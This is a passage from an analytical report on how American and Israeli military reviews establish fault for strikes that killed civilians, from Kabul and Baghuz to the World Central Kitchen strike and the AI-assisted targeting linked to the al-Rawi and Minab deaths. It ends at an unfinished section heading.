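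Said concluded that the people involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat to American forces at the airport. They were wrong about both the car and who was near it. Said attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law, including the law of war.

The summary supports the finding of honest error better than the legal one. As at Kunduz, an honest but unreasonable mistake could still breach the duty of precaution. The summary calls the use of the rules of engagement "understandable" given the threat. It does not explain why the checks for civilians were adequate, although Said recommended reviewing them. The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin". Outsiders cannot judge whether that was true of this strike, because the intelligence is in the classified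 report.

According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Said found no criminal negligence and left accountability to the chain of command. Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, for recommendations. They recommended better procedures but no punishments, and Austin agreed in December 2021. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said that the process had broken down and that the cause was not negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. McKenzie was poorly placed to advise Austin, since the strike cell belonged to his own command and he had publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

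There is a reasonable case for leniency. If the car had contained a bomb, the same decision on the same evidence would probably have won praise, so punishing the analysts could have reflected outcome bias. It is also hard to say which of them should have objected. The new procedures that Said recommended to reduce confirmation bias suggest that nobody in the cell had a clear duty to argue against the prevailing view, so nobody could be faulted for failing to do so. Similarly, the Kunduz investigators never settled whose job it was to check the no-strike list by hand.

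The people who designed the strike process could have given someone that duty. Whether they were at fault depends partly on whether they had been warned, and the Pentagon had recorded similar errors in its files for years.

### What 1,311 assessments show

The journalist Azmat Khan began requesting the military's casualty assessments in March 2017 and later sued to get them. According to The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files*, her requests and lawsuit produced more than 1,300 reports, totalling over 5,400 pages, on air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed the reports together to look for patterns, which military officials admitted they had never done.

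| What the newspaper counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Assessments obtained | 1,311 |
| Reports of civilian harm accepted as credible | 216, or about one in six |
| Full investigation recommended | Fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases |
| Investigators visited the site | One case |
| Investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses | Two cases |
| Finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action | None |

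According to *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), the campaign group Consistent Life Network's summary of the articles, assessors usually rejected a report because the evidence was too vague or insufficient, or because the military had no record of a strike at that time and place. Both reasons can be sound, since some allegations were surely mistaken or concerned another country's aircraft. But vague evidence is a weak reason for rejection when nobody has tried to contact a witness, and a missing record justifies rejection only if the strike logs are complete and the assessor has searched for the right village on the right day.

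The accepted cases resemble Kabul in many ways. In Ramadi in November 2015, American forces watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building that they took for an Islamic State fighting position, and they struck it. A military review later established that the object was a child. In early 2017 an aircraft hit a car in Mosul that was thought to contain a bomb but was carrying a couple and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting. The New York Times reports that neither case led to a finding of wrongdoing. Misidentification of this kind occurred in 17 per cent of the credible cases but accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

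The assessors could share the assumptions of the people who had ordered the strike. Khan told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the first file to arrive described people opening gates as an "ISIS tactic". The file also noted that no women or children appeared in the footage, which was filmed during the hottest hours of the day, when families would have been indoors.

Khan's reporting on the ground revealed much larger errors than the files record. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they believed were three staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. The bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering, and Khan found that more than 120 villagers had died. The military accepted that up to 24 civilians might have been killed among the fighters.

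The 1,311 files appear to be only part of a larger set. Khan's team visited more than 100 casualty sites, enough to show that many assessments were wrong but not to estimate an error rate for the rest. Witnesses interviewed years later can also misremember, or have reasons to distort their accounts.

The absence of any recorded discipline should be interpreted cautiously, because assessments are not meant to find fault, and a commander might have punished someone through separate proceedings that these files would not record. The share of credible cases sent for full investigation is more informative, because a finding of fault would normally start with an investigation. At most 12 per cent of credible cases were sent, which would be about 26 of the 1,311 cases overall.

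The figures also support Mahanty's argument that assessments replaced fuller inquiries. The command investigators in Mahanty's study seldom spoke to civilians, and the assessors almost never did.

### Baghuz, where a review was itself reviewed

On 18 March 2019, near the end of the campaign against Islamic State, American aircraft bombed a site near the Syrian town of Baghuz to help partner forces who were under heavy fire. Central Command first acknowledged the strikes publicly in November 2021, after New York Times reporters sent it their findings, according to Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike*. It said that 80 people died, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not say whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians.

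Austin then ordered a review of the strike and of how the military had handled it. General Michael Garrett, who commanded the Army's forces in the United States, led a team of 20 people. They examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video, according to the U.S. Army summary of the review. After receiving Garrett's first findings, Austin asked him to look further into the decisions that followed the strike and whether the reporting had complied with policy.

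Garrett found no violation of the law of war. The ground force commander had tried to distinguish civilians from fighters but lacked "fully accurate" information, as Middle East Eye's *US: Pentagon rejects claims it hid civilian casualties in 2019 Syria strike* reports. Garrett counted four civilians and 52 fighters killed; 51 of the fighters were men and one was a child.

Garrett was more critical of what happened afterwards. Common Dreams (2022) quotes him on "policy compliance deficiencies at multiple levels of command", which had caused long delays in reporting the casualties. That comes close to fault in the strict sense, since reporting on time is a duty and a level of command is an office. But he found no malice or attempt at concealment, and the military did not discipline the ground force commander or anyone else, according to PBS (2022).

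Eugene Tate, who had tried to investigate the strike for the Pentagon's inspector general, disagreed about concealment and said he had seen senior officials try to bury reports of the strike. He summed up the official line as "Mistakes were made but there was no wrongdoing". Human Rights Watch objected in *US: Flawed Military Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria* (2022) that the Pentagon had released only a summary. CIVIC, the organisation for which Mahanty studied command investigations, noted that the summary does not explain how the team told fighters from civilians or say whether it heard from any survivors. American officials had told The New York Times that an assessment of the strike counted every adult male as a fighter. If Garrett's team used the same rule, that would explain much of the difference between his figures and Central Command's earlier ones.

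A second review can check quite well whether officers met their deadlines, because the paperwork survives, but it is much less able to establish who died if the first investigators never collected evidence of the deaths.

Austin was disappointed with the original handling. But his memorandum to commanders, the Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents* (2022), describes the harm from delay mainly as damage to how the department is perceived. Austin wrote that slow processes can suggest the department does not care about civilians, even when an operation is lawful.

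### The reform and its attitude to fault

Austin had already ordered a wider reform in January 2022, a month after Khan's articles appeared. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan followed in August, with 11 objectives and 133 actions for the Pentagon to complete by autumn 2025. It drew on nine studies of earlier failures and adopted most of their recommendations. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued an instruction that turned much of the plan into standing policy. The instruction applied to the entire department (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*).

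The evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General gives the most detailed account of how far the reform got.

| Part of the reform | What it was meant to change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment cells in each command | Trained staff would assess reports of harm in a consistent way | Most commands set them up; few had exercised them |
| Shared data platform | Reviews would go into one standard record, so that lessons could spread | The Army stopped funding it in 2025 |
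| Red teams and bias training | Someone would have the job of challenging a target identification before a strike | The Army halted funding for its instructors |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Experts would train staff, help commands with analysis and collect lessons | It survives with a small staff |
| Steering committee | Senior officials would oversee the plan | It last met in December 2024 |

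None of the 11 objectives concerns discipline, and the omission looks deliberate. The 2023 instruction, which sets the rules for casualty assessments, also separates the question of harm from that of misconduct. Safety investigations follow similar reasoning, since people are expected to report more when an inquiry does not threaten them. The separation made sense after the casualty files showed that the military often failed even to establish that civilians had died. But it did not change the process for finding fault, because a commander still had to decide to order a fuller investigation.

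Even so, parts of the reform could have made fault easier to establish. One action in the plan was meant to standardise officers' terms for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff added standard terms throughout its doctrine, but it never defined how certain a commander must be that a target is the right one. The inspector general's evaluators thought this omission might fall short of the plan's intent, while the Joint Staff replied that the action had not required a definition. Without a defined threshold, a reviewer has difficulty showing that a commander was not certain enough. The Joint Staff also left out minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult.

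The data platform could have mattered even more, because with a searchable record, an inquiry could have shown that a command had made the same error before and had known about it. The evaluation's main text describes the platform as on track for first use in October 2025, but an appendix reports that test users had found it unusable.

A strike on 3 May 2023 gives some idea of how reviews changed during the reform. US forces aimed at a senior al-Qaeda leader in north-west Syria and killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto. General Michael Kurilla, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), ordered a full command investigation. A year after the strike, CENTCOM publicly admitted the misidentification in *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024). It also concluded that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict and that some procedures could be improved. The inquiry was more thorough than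 almost any in the casualty files, but it reached the same conclusion about fault as the Kabul review.

### The cuts, and what remains

By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the evaluation gives both figures) and fully completed none. Slow hiring and weak direction from the steering committee had hindered the work. These problems began under the Biden administration, and Just Security notes that CIVIC's earlier research had found many of them.

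That month the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed shrinking or abolishing the Center. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the 2023 instruction. In March, staff at the Pentagon's civilian harm policy office learned that their office and the Center would close, The Spokesman-Review reported. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center. By June the Army had merged the Center into other policy offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025).

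Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (2026) describes how the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had polled commanders on three options. Nine chose the mildest, a 65 per cent cut, and two refused all three and asked to keep the whole programme. The staff then fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command had asked to keep 16 people and was left with one. (The Intercept puts its original team at ten.)

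Among supporters of the cuts, the Army called the programme redundant, and Hegseth regarded the rules on using force as overbearing. Closing the Center would have removed no formal safeguard, because it could not approve or veto strikes and had no part in legal review, as the Daily Herald reported. But Central Command had warned in a memorandum that cutting its team would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". Democratic senators have since asked whether the cuts contributed to the Minab school strike. An inquiry into who was at fault for a misidentification could cite the memorandum as evidence of a written warning before the harm occurred.

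Commanders may also have fewer rules to break. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former national security staff who describe how the administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and widened the categories of target. An attack that would once have breached the rules of engagement may now comply with them, which would leave a reviewer with no breach to report.

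Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, with uniform standards for recording and investigating reports and a public way to submit them. A second law requires it to have the Center. The 2023 instruction was still in place at the time of the inspector general's May 2026 evaluation, though the Pentagon expected to finish reviewing the policy by the end of the year. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the department was complying, because it had appointed a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general's office replied that the law also requires the official to make sure the policy works. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader "You are in violation of the law right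 now" at a hearing.

The aftermath of the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026 showed how practice differed from the written policy. The Intercept reported that Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command but found that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told the group to send the evidence to the Center, whose remaining staff may not investigate major incidents. In *From Promise to Peril*, Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue that the retreat has also left victims without access to compensation or other amends.

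Colby proposed a partial restoration in April 2026. It would provide 70 full-time posts, rebuild the teams in the regional commands and move the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Hegseth had not approved it by the end of August, according to Fadel and Bowman (2026), *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*. In September, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, as part of an effort the United States had helped found. No American delegation attended, according to Allam and Rose (2026), *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

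## Israel's reviews in Gaza and the World Central Kitchen strike

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three vehicles of World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American food charity, killing an Australian, an American-Canadian, a Pole, a Palestinian and three British security staff. Four days later, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced penalties for five officers, whereas the Pentagon had punished nobody for a similar mistake in the Kabul strike.

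The fullest public account is the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), by Mark Binskin, a former chief of Australia's defence force. Binskin had no power to compel evidence, but the IDF answered his questions and let him watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

### What the operators saw

World Central Kitchen was moving food from a jetty to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah. It had given the Israeli liaison office for aid work a list of the vehicles, the people and the route. The IDF put these details in an annex to its orders for the delivery, but Southern Command, which ran the war in Gaza, sent out the annex some hours after the main order. The brigade staff who directed the drones that night did not know what the annex contained.

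On the way, a local guard on top of an aid truck fired a gun into the air. WCK required guards to be unarmed, and Binskin could not establish why these men had weapons. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, saw the shot on the drone video and took it as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At the warehouse, two to four gunmen mingled with other people around WCK's cars. The major and the brigade's chief of staff, a reserve colonel, classified the gunmen as Hamas, and the brigade asked for permission to strike the cars. Higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander also prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

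Then the group split up. The gunmen drove north in their own vehicle. A drone followed them for about three minutes, but the brigade gave up on them because they were about to enter another building. A drone operator mistakenly thought a WCK driver had put a gun into one of the charity's cars. The IDF recognised the mistake the next morning when it studied the video. The three cars headed for the coast road with no gunmen in them, and the brigade attacked them. The missiles struck about two minutes apart. Survivors from the first car ran to the second, survivors from the second ran to the third, and everyone in the third car died.

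The brigade had asked the liaison office about the gunmen while the convoy was on its way. The liaison officers could not reach the convoy, so they contacted WCK's headquarters in the United States, which eventually got through to a worker at the warehouse on WhatsApp. The worker replied that the guards had "fake guns". The messages seem to have continued after the missiles hit.

### Which rules the brigade broke

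The cars were in a zone where any strike needed the division commander's approval. The brigade staff decided on their own that the cars had become legitimate targets once they left the trucks. The head of the Israeli inquiry told Binskin that the staff had misinterpreted the division commander's direction, though it is unclear whether the direction was a formal order. Israel Hayom (2024) reports another rule, that operators must have several visual reasons to identify a target as a threat, but the colonel had approved the strikes based on one observation by the major.

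The clearest breach came after the first missile. The brigade's attack cell was required to identify each target again, but it did not do so for the second and third cars. Binskin attributes one death to the mistaken identification and the other six to this breach. The IDF's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) was harsher, describing all three strikes as a serious violation of orders and procedures.

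### Quick discipline and a slow legal decision

The chief of the general staff, Herzi Halevi, dismissed the major and the colonel from their posts. He formally reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the head of Southern Command. Their names or posts were public, and the IDF had stated which procedures failed, so this was a finding of fault in the strict sense.

Binskin considered these measures timely and apparently appropriate. He noted that Australia could not have issued the reprimands so fast, because its officers have a right to reply first. Because of the speed, the investigators also reported without speaking to WCK or its security company, and their public statement left out the annex that had not reached the brigade and the fact that the drone operators could not see the WCK logos on the cars' roofs in the dark.

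The IDF did not decide on criminal charges until 19 August 2026. In its *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026), the chief military prosecutor acknowledged "serious failures" but found no reasonable suspicion of a crime, given the suspicious signs the officers had seen. There would be no criminal investigation or further discipline.

The published reasoning has two weaknesses. It cites the cars' departure from their approved route as one of those signs, although Binskin had concluded that the brigade decided to attack before they turned south. It also does not mention the division commander's direction or the failure to re-identify the second and third cars. Binskin had explained that if Israeli prosecutors could not prove an unlawful killing, they could charge someone with disobeying orders, such as the rules of engagement. The officers may have had a good defence,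 such as having honestly misunderstood the direction with only minutes to act, but the prosecutor's statement does not discuss it.

World Central Kitchen (2026) rejected the decision and again demanded an independent commission. It maintains that the IDF knew the team's movements and that its staff were unarmed. The liaison office knew the plan, but Binskin's evidence suggests that the brigade did not. Britain, Australia and Canada called the announcement "shameful" in a joint statement quoted by The National (2026).

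### How the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism works

The General Staff's Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism (FFAM) investigated the strike. The IDF set it up in 2014 on the recommendation of the Turkel Commission, a public inquiry that followed a deadly Israeli raid on ships bound for Gaza. The IDF's *Addressing Alleged Misconduct in the Context of the War in Gaza* (2024) describes how the FFAM handles cases.

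1. Military lawyers screen each allegation. If the facts could hardly be lawful combat, as with looting or the abuse of a prisoner, the case goes straight to the military police.
2. Most allegations about combat go to the FFAM, because a civilian death can result from a lawful attack. Its staff are officers and civilians from outside the chain of command for the war, under a major general. Soldiers must cooperate with them.
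3. The FFAM sends its findings to the Military Advocate General, the IDF's chief lawyer. The Advocate General can close the case, order a criminal investigation, or refer it to commanders for discipline.
4. If there is a criminal investigation, the military police must collect the evidence again, because the FFAM's material is privileged.

The FFAM therefore serves as a safety investigation and also helps a prosecutor decide whether to act. The privilege delays any criminal case. Noa Cohen of the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din argues that the delay gives soldiers time to coordinate their stories, according to Drop Site News' *There Have Only Been 3 Criminal Indictments Against Israeli Soldiers*.

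Israel's system is formally more independent than the American one. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that commanders cannot overrule the Advocate General on legal questions, and that the attorney general and the Supreme Court can review decisions not to prosecute. Its writer, a former consultant to the Turkel Commission, calls the structure sound but takes no position on how well it has worked in this war.

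Yesh Din's main objection is that the Advocate General also advises the army on which attacks are lawful. The lawyers who give that advice work separately from the military prosecutors and share only a chief with them. This separation is a reasonable protection when a review examines whether a major misread a video, but a much weaker one when it examines whether a policy was lawful, because the Advocate General may have approved the policy.

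There are also doubts about expertise and political pressure. In leaked comments quoted by Drop Site News, a justice ministry official wrote that the FFAM was supposed to include people with legal and investigative experience, but that "in practice this doesn't really happen". *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case* (Shany and Cohen, 2026) describes how, after a public scandal involving the previous Advocate General, a new one withdrew charges against soldiers accused of seriously abusing a Palestinian detainee. In the WCK case, the new Advocate General stepped aside because of a past professional connection with someone involved.

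### What the counts show

Three sets of figures can be used to compare the FFAM's results with its purpose. Yesh Din obtained some from the military through freedom of information requests, and one of its researchers updated them in +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*. The Guardian's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse* describes a separate count that the monitoring group Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) made from English-language news reports.

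| Cases counted | Number | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to the FFAM from earlier Gaza operations, 2014–2021 | 664 | 41 criminal investigations; one conviction |
| Referrals to the FFAM, October 2023 to mid-August 2024 | 1,456 | About 150 reviews complete by August 2026, possibly including later referrals; four known criminal investigations |
| Incidents in AOAV's count, October 2023 to June 2025 | 52 | One prison sentence; five findings of a violation; seven closed without fault; 39 unresolved |

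The earlier operations led to one conviction. A tank commander who had authorised the shooting of a farmer was sentenced to 30 days of military work.

AOAV's result became known as "88 per cent", but 39 of the 46 cases behind that figure had no reported outcome. The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says* suggests that they were over. Only 13 of the 52 cases had ended, and the military had found a violation in six of them, including the WCK strike. The IDF finds fault fairly often in the notorious cases it finishes, but it finishes few of them. The prison sentence was for beating detainees, not for targeting.

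The IDF replied that civilian deaths "generally do not, in and of themselves" suggest a crime, that it had opened dozens of military police investigations, and that most were still going on. The first point is legally correct. But of the 74 criminal investigations that the IDF had reported by August 2024, most were about detainees and only six concerned the illegal use of force. According to Just Security, Israel had indicted ten soldiers by August 2026 and convicted two, one for mistreating detainees and the other for theft.

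Slow reviews also delay learning. The IDF's August 2026 announcement covered three other incidents that had happened before the WCK strike, and all three involved a possible failure to pass on information about aid workers:

- In November 2023, troops at a checkpoint did not know that a convoy of the medical charity MSF had final approval to travel. The convoy turned back, and warning shots from other soldiers may have killed two people.
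- In January 2024, two paramedics died on their way to rescue a five-year-old girl, Hind Rajab, although the Red Crescent had coordinated their ambulance's journey with the army. She died too. The military police are now investigating.
- In February 2024, troops shelled a building without the up-to-date information that MSF was using it. Two women died.

The military's guidelines allow 30 days for an initial assessment, according to +972 Magazine. If the FFAM had kept to that limit, the IDF would probably have known about all three failures before 1 April. After the WCK strike, the IDF changed its rules for approving strikes and created a joint cell to coordinate with aid groups. Binskin could not judge the new approval rules because the IDF did not give him the details.

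### Lavender and Gospel

The WCK strike did not depend on a target-generation system. The head of the FFAM told Binskin that the brigade had identified the gunmen as Hamas from the drone video alone. Two days after the strike, journalists reported how software was producing targets in the same war.

Lavender and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) are decision-support systems. Sylvia (2025) explains that Gospel helps create target profiles of buildings and other fixed sites, while Lavender helps create profiles of people.

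+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on testimony from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It reports that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. It also reports that officers had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not have to check why it had chosen someone. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source describes acting as a "rubber stamp" and spending about 20 seconds on each target to check that the target was male.

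The other is the IDF's public statements. Fortune (2024) reported the IDF's reply to the article, which described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the IDF has said that Gospel produces a recommendation for a human researcher, and that the aim is a "complete match" between the machine's result and the person's. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the IDF said the tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

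These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer can approve every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. They disagree about how carefully people checked, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can verify the claims without full access to the systems. It also finds no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against blaming the software too quickly. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules".

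The IDF says it examines exceptional incidents, but it does not appear to have published any review that identifies Lavender or Gospel as the source of a strike's target. None of the five decisions of August 2026 mentions either system. The IDF has also not published a figure for how many of the people Lavender marked were not militants.

### Why one error left a public record

The WCK strike was unusually easy to recognise as a mistake. The victims were well-known aid workers, six of them from countries friendly to Israel, and the IDF already had their names and photographs on file. But when a strike kills a man whom Lavender has marked as a junior militant, the army's records support the claim that he was one. His family may know that he wasn't, but they cannot see the file. Such a death may never reach the FFAM, because nothing about it looks exceptional.

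The WCK officers had also broken a specific rule, whereas an officer who approved a Lavender target after 20 seconds had not, if Abraham's sources are right. Any fault would then lie with whoever set the procedure, as with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. *How Israel plans to whitewash its war crimes in Gaza*, a +972 Magazine article by the writer of a Yesh Din report, says that Israel's legal system had never investigated its policies on the use of force or the senior people who set them.

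A review of a single case also can't reveal an error rate. If one in a hundred of the 37,000 marks was wrong, the list would have included 370 people who were not militants. (Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked.) An investigator who examined the death of one of those 370 might find a plausible mistake given the intelligence available. To learn whether the system, or the decision to trust it, was at fault, investigators would have to check many marks against what the army later learned. The IDF may have done this privately, as it has good military reasons to want the answer.

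## AI-assisted targeting and the al-Rawi and Minab strikes

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, died in Iraq on the night of 2 February 2024, when an American strike hit a parked car a few metres away from him. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, after a drone had killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Software helped to find the night's targets, according to Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer. Moore told Bloomberg that the military had been looking for possible threats with computer vision, which is software that recognises objects in images. By contrast, the IDF does not appear to have publicly linked any particular death in Gaza to Lavender or Gospel.

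The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes. In January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's brother a condolence letter that did not explain what had happened or whether anyone would be held accountable. Airwars and The Independent identified al-Rawi as the victim in a joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), and asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that the military had conducted a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

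The spokesperson then added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars treats the two statements as an apparent contradiction. Both could be true, but the second makes the first very weak evidence that AI was not used, since an investigator would also find no indication of AI if it had been used but not recorded in the file. Airwars has read hundreds of American casualty assessments, and none of them examined the technology used to choose the target.

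### What a reviewer would need to know

Suppose a program marks an object in a drone image as a rocket launcher. An analyst compares the mark with other intelligence and opens a target file with a location and a description. Unless the analyst notes that a program found the object first, the file looks the same as one for an object that a person found unaided.

At least four explanations of al-Rawi's death fit what is publicly known. The software may have misclassified an ordinary car as a military vehicle, and an analyst may have accepted the error. The software may have correctly marked a car that an analyst then wrongly connected to a militia. An analyst may have found the car without software. Or the car may have been a lawful target, and the staff may have missed a young man standing near it.

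Fault depends on what led to the strike. If the software misread the image, the people who tested it and approved it for this use may have failed in a duty. If the car was a lawful target, the AI hardly matters, and a reviewer should look at the estimate of civilian harm. To tell which case applies, the reviewer needs to know what the program displayed, what the analyst did with it, and what other intelligence was available. Interviews are a poor substitute for records, since an analyst who handled dozens of targets that week may not remember one car.

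Rear Admiral Fogarty could blame the crew of the Vincennes for misreading the data only because Aegis had recorded it on tape. Without a similar record of the al-Rawi strike, a reviewer cannot determine whether the software was at fault. Airwars suggested that al-Rawi's was the first civilian death the US military has accepted from an AI-assisted strike, but the military says it cannot establish whether AI was used.

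The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the military, has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Whitworth, said in 2025 that the agency had done this because it used AI so routinely. A label would have answered Airwars' question about al-Rawi, but a reviewer would still not know whether the program had been right or whether anyone had checked its output.

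### What Maven does

Two related things are called Maven. Project Maven is a government programme that the Pentagon began and the NGA later adopted. It uses computer vision to find objects in satellite images, video and radar data. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's commercial software, which combines the results with other intelligence on one screen. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how planners use the software to review suggested targets, rank them, and choose munitions by clicking and dragging. Anthropic's language model, Claude, scans and summarises documents for the system.

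The main benefit of AI-assisted targeting is speed. Whitworth said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, and that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, much faster than any person could check them.

Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate was below 30 per cent. The data come from a 2024 report, so the current software may do better. These figures could be relevant to the al-Rawi strike if a program was looking for vehicles in the desert that night. They have little to do with the strike on the school in Minab two years later, because American analysts had known about that fixed building for years and were mistaken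 about its use.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times (2026) examined the images and found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

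The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the target to Central Command. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that investigators did not yet fully understand how this had happened.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises later Los Angeles Times reporting that explains part of what happened at Minab. The military's official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and GAO criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to MIDB, and the note never reached the commanders who would later need it.

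Other analysts then reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. According to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews may be more damaging than the missing connection. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, or from about 2019. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, so if both reports are right, the imagery was recent enough to show a school. Perhaps the analysts checked only that the building was still standing or, like the strike cell in Kabul, saw what the file had led them to expect.

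A more recent satellite image or a search of Iranian business listings could have revealed the mistake. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school through such a search.

### The first day of the war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A Bloomberg investigation published in September gives the most detailed account of how they prepared, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a commentary hostile to the administration, summarises the investigation. The order for a large assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. Maven let them build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some Central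 Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence on Minab, but it did not.

CNN's sources give a different reason why nobody rechecked the site. Three of them said the platform used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the attack on the school.

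These accounts are hard to reconcile. If staff trusted software to catch old intelligence and it gave no warning, they showed something like automation bias, but if commanders overrode a warning, they did the opposite. Both could have happened, since analysts may have relied on Maven while their superiors dismissed alerts from a separate database. An alert that a file is old is also less specific than an alert that the building now looks like a school. All of these sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published the records that would settle the matter.

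Two further checks might have caught the mistake. Albergotti's sources expected human reviewers to have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but those who saw only the old information would have had little reason to ask. The other check is formal vetting. The Los Angeles Times reported that vetting is optional under current doctrine and that it is unclear whether Central Command used it for these targets. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But if vetting was optional, a commander who skipped it may not have broken a rule.

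Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

The number of targets does not by itself excuse the lack of checks. If an analyst needed an hour to compare one target with a recent image and search for it in public listings, checking 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours. About 21 analyst posts, staffed around the clock, could do that in two days. Real checks may take longer, and some targets surely emerged late, but the base at Minab did not. Central Command had probably kept it on a list for years, so analysts could have checked it long before anyone ordered an attack.

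No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike, according to Bloomberg. The only such specialist left at Central Command after the staff cuts could not have vetoed the target, but could have asked for a newer picture.

### Counting the dead

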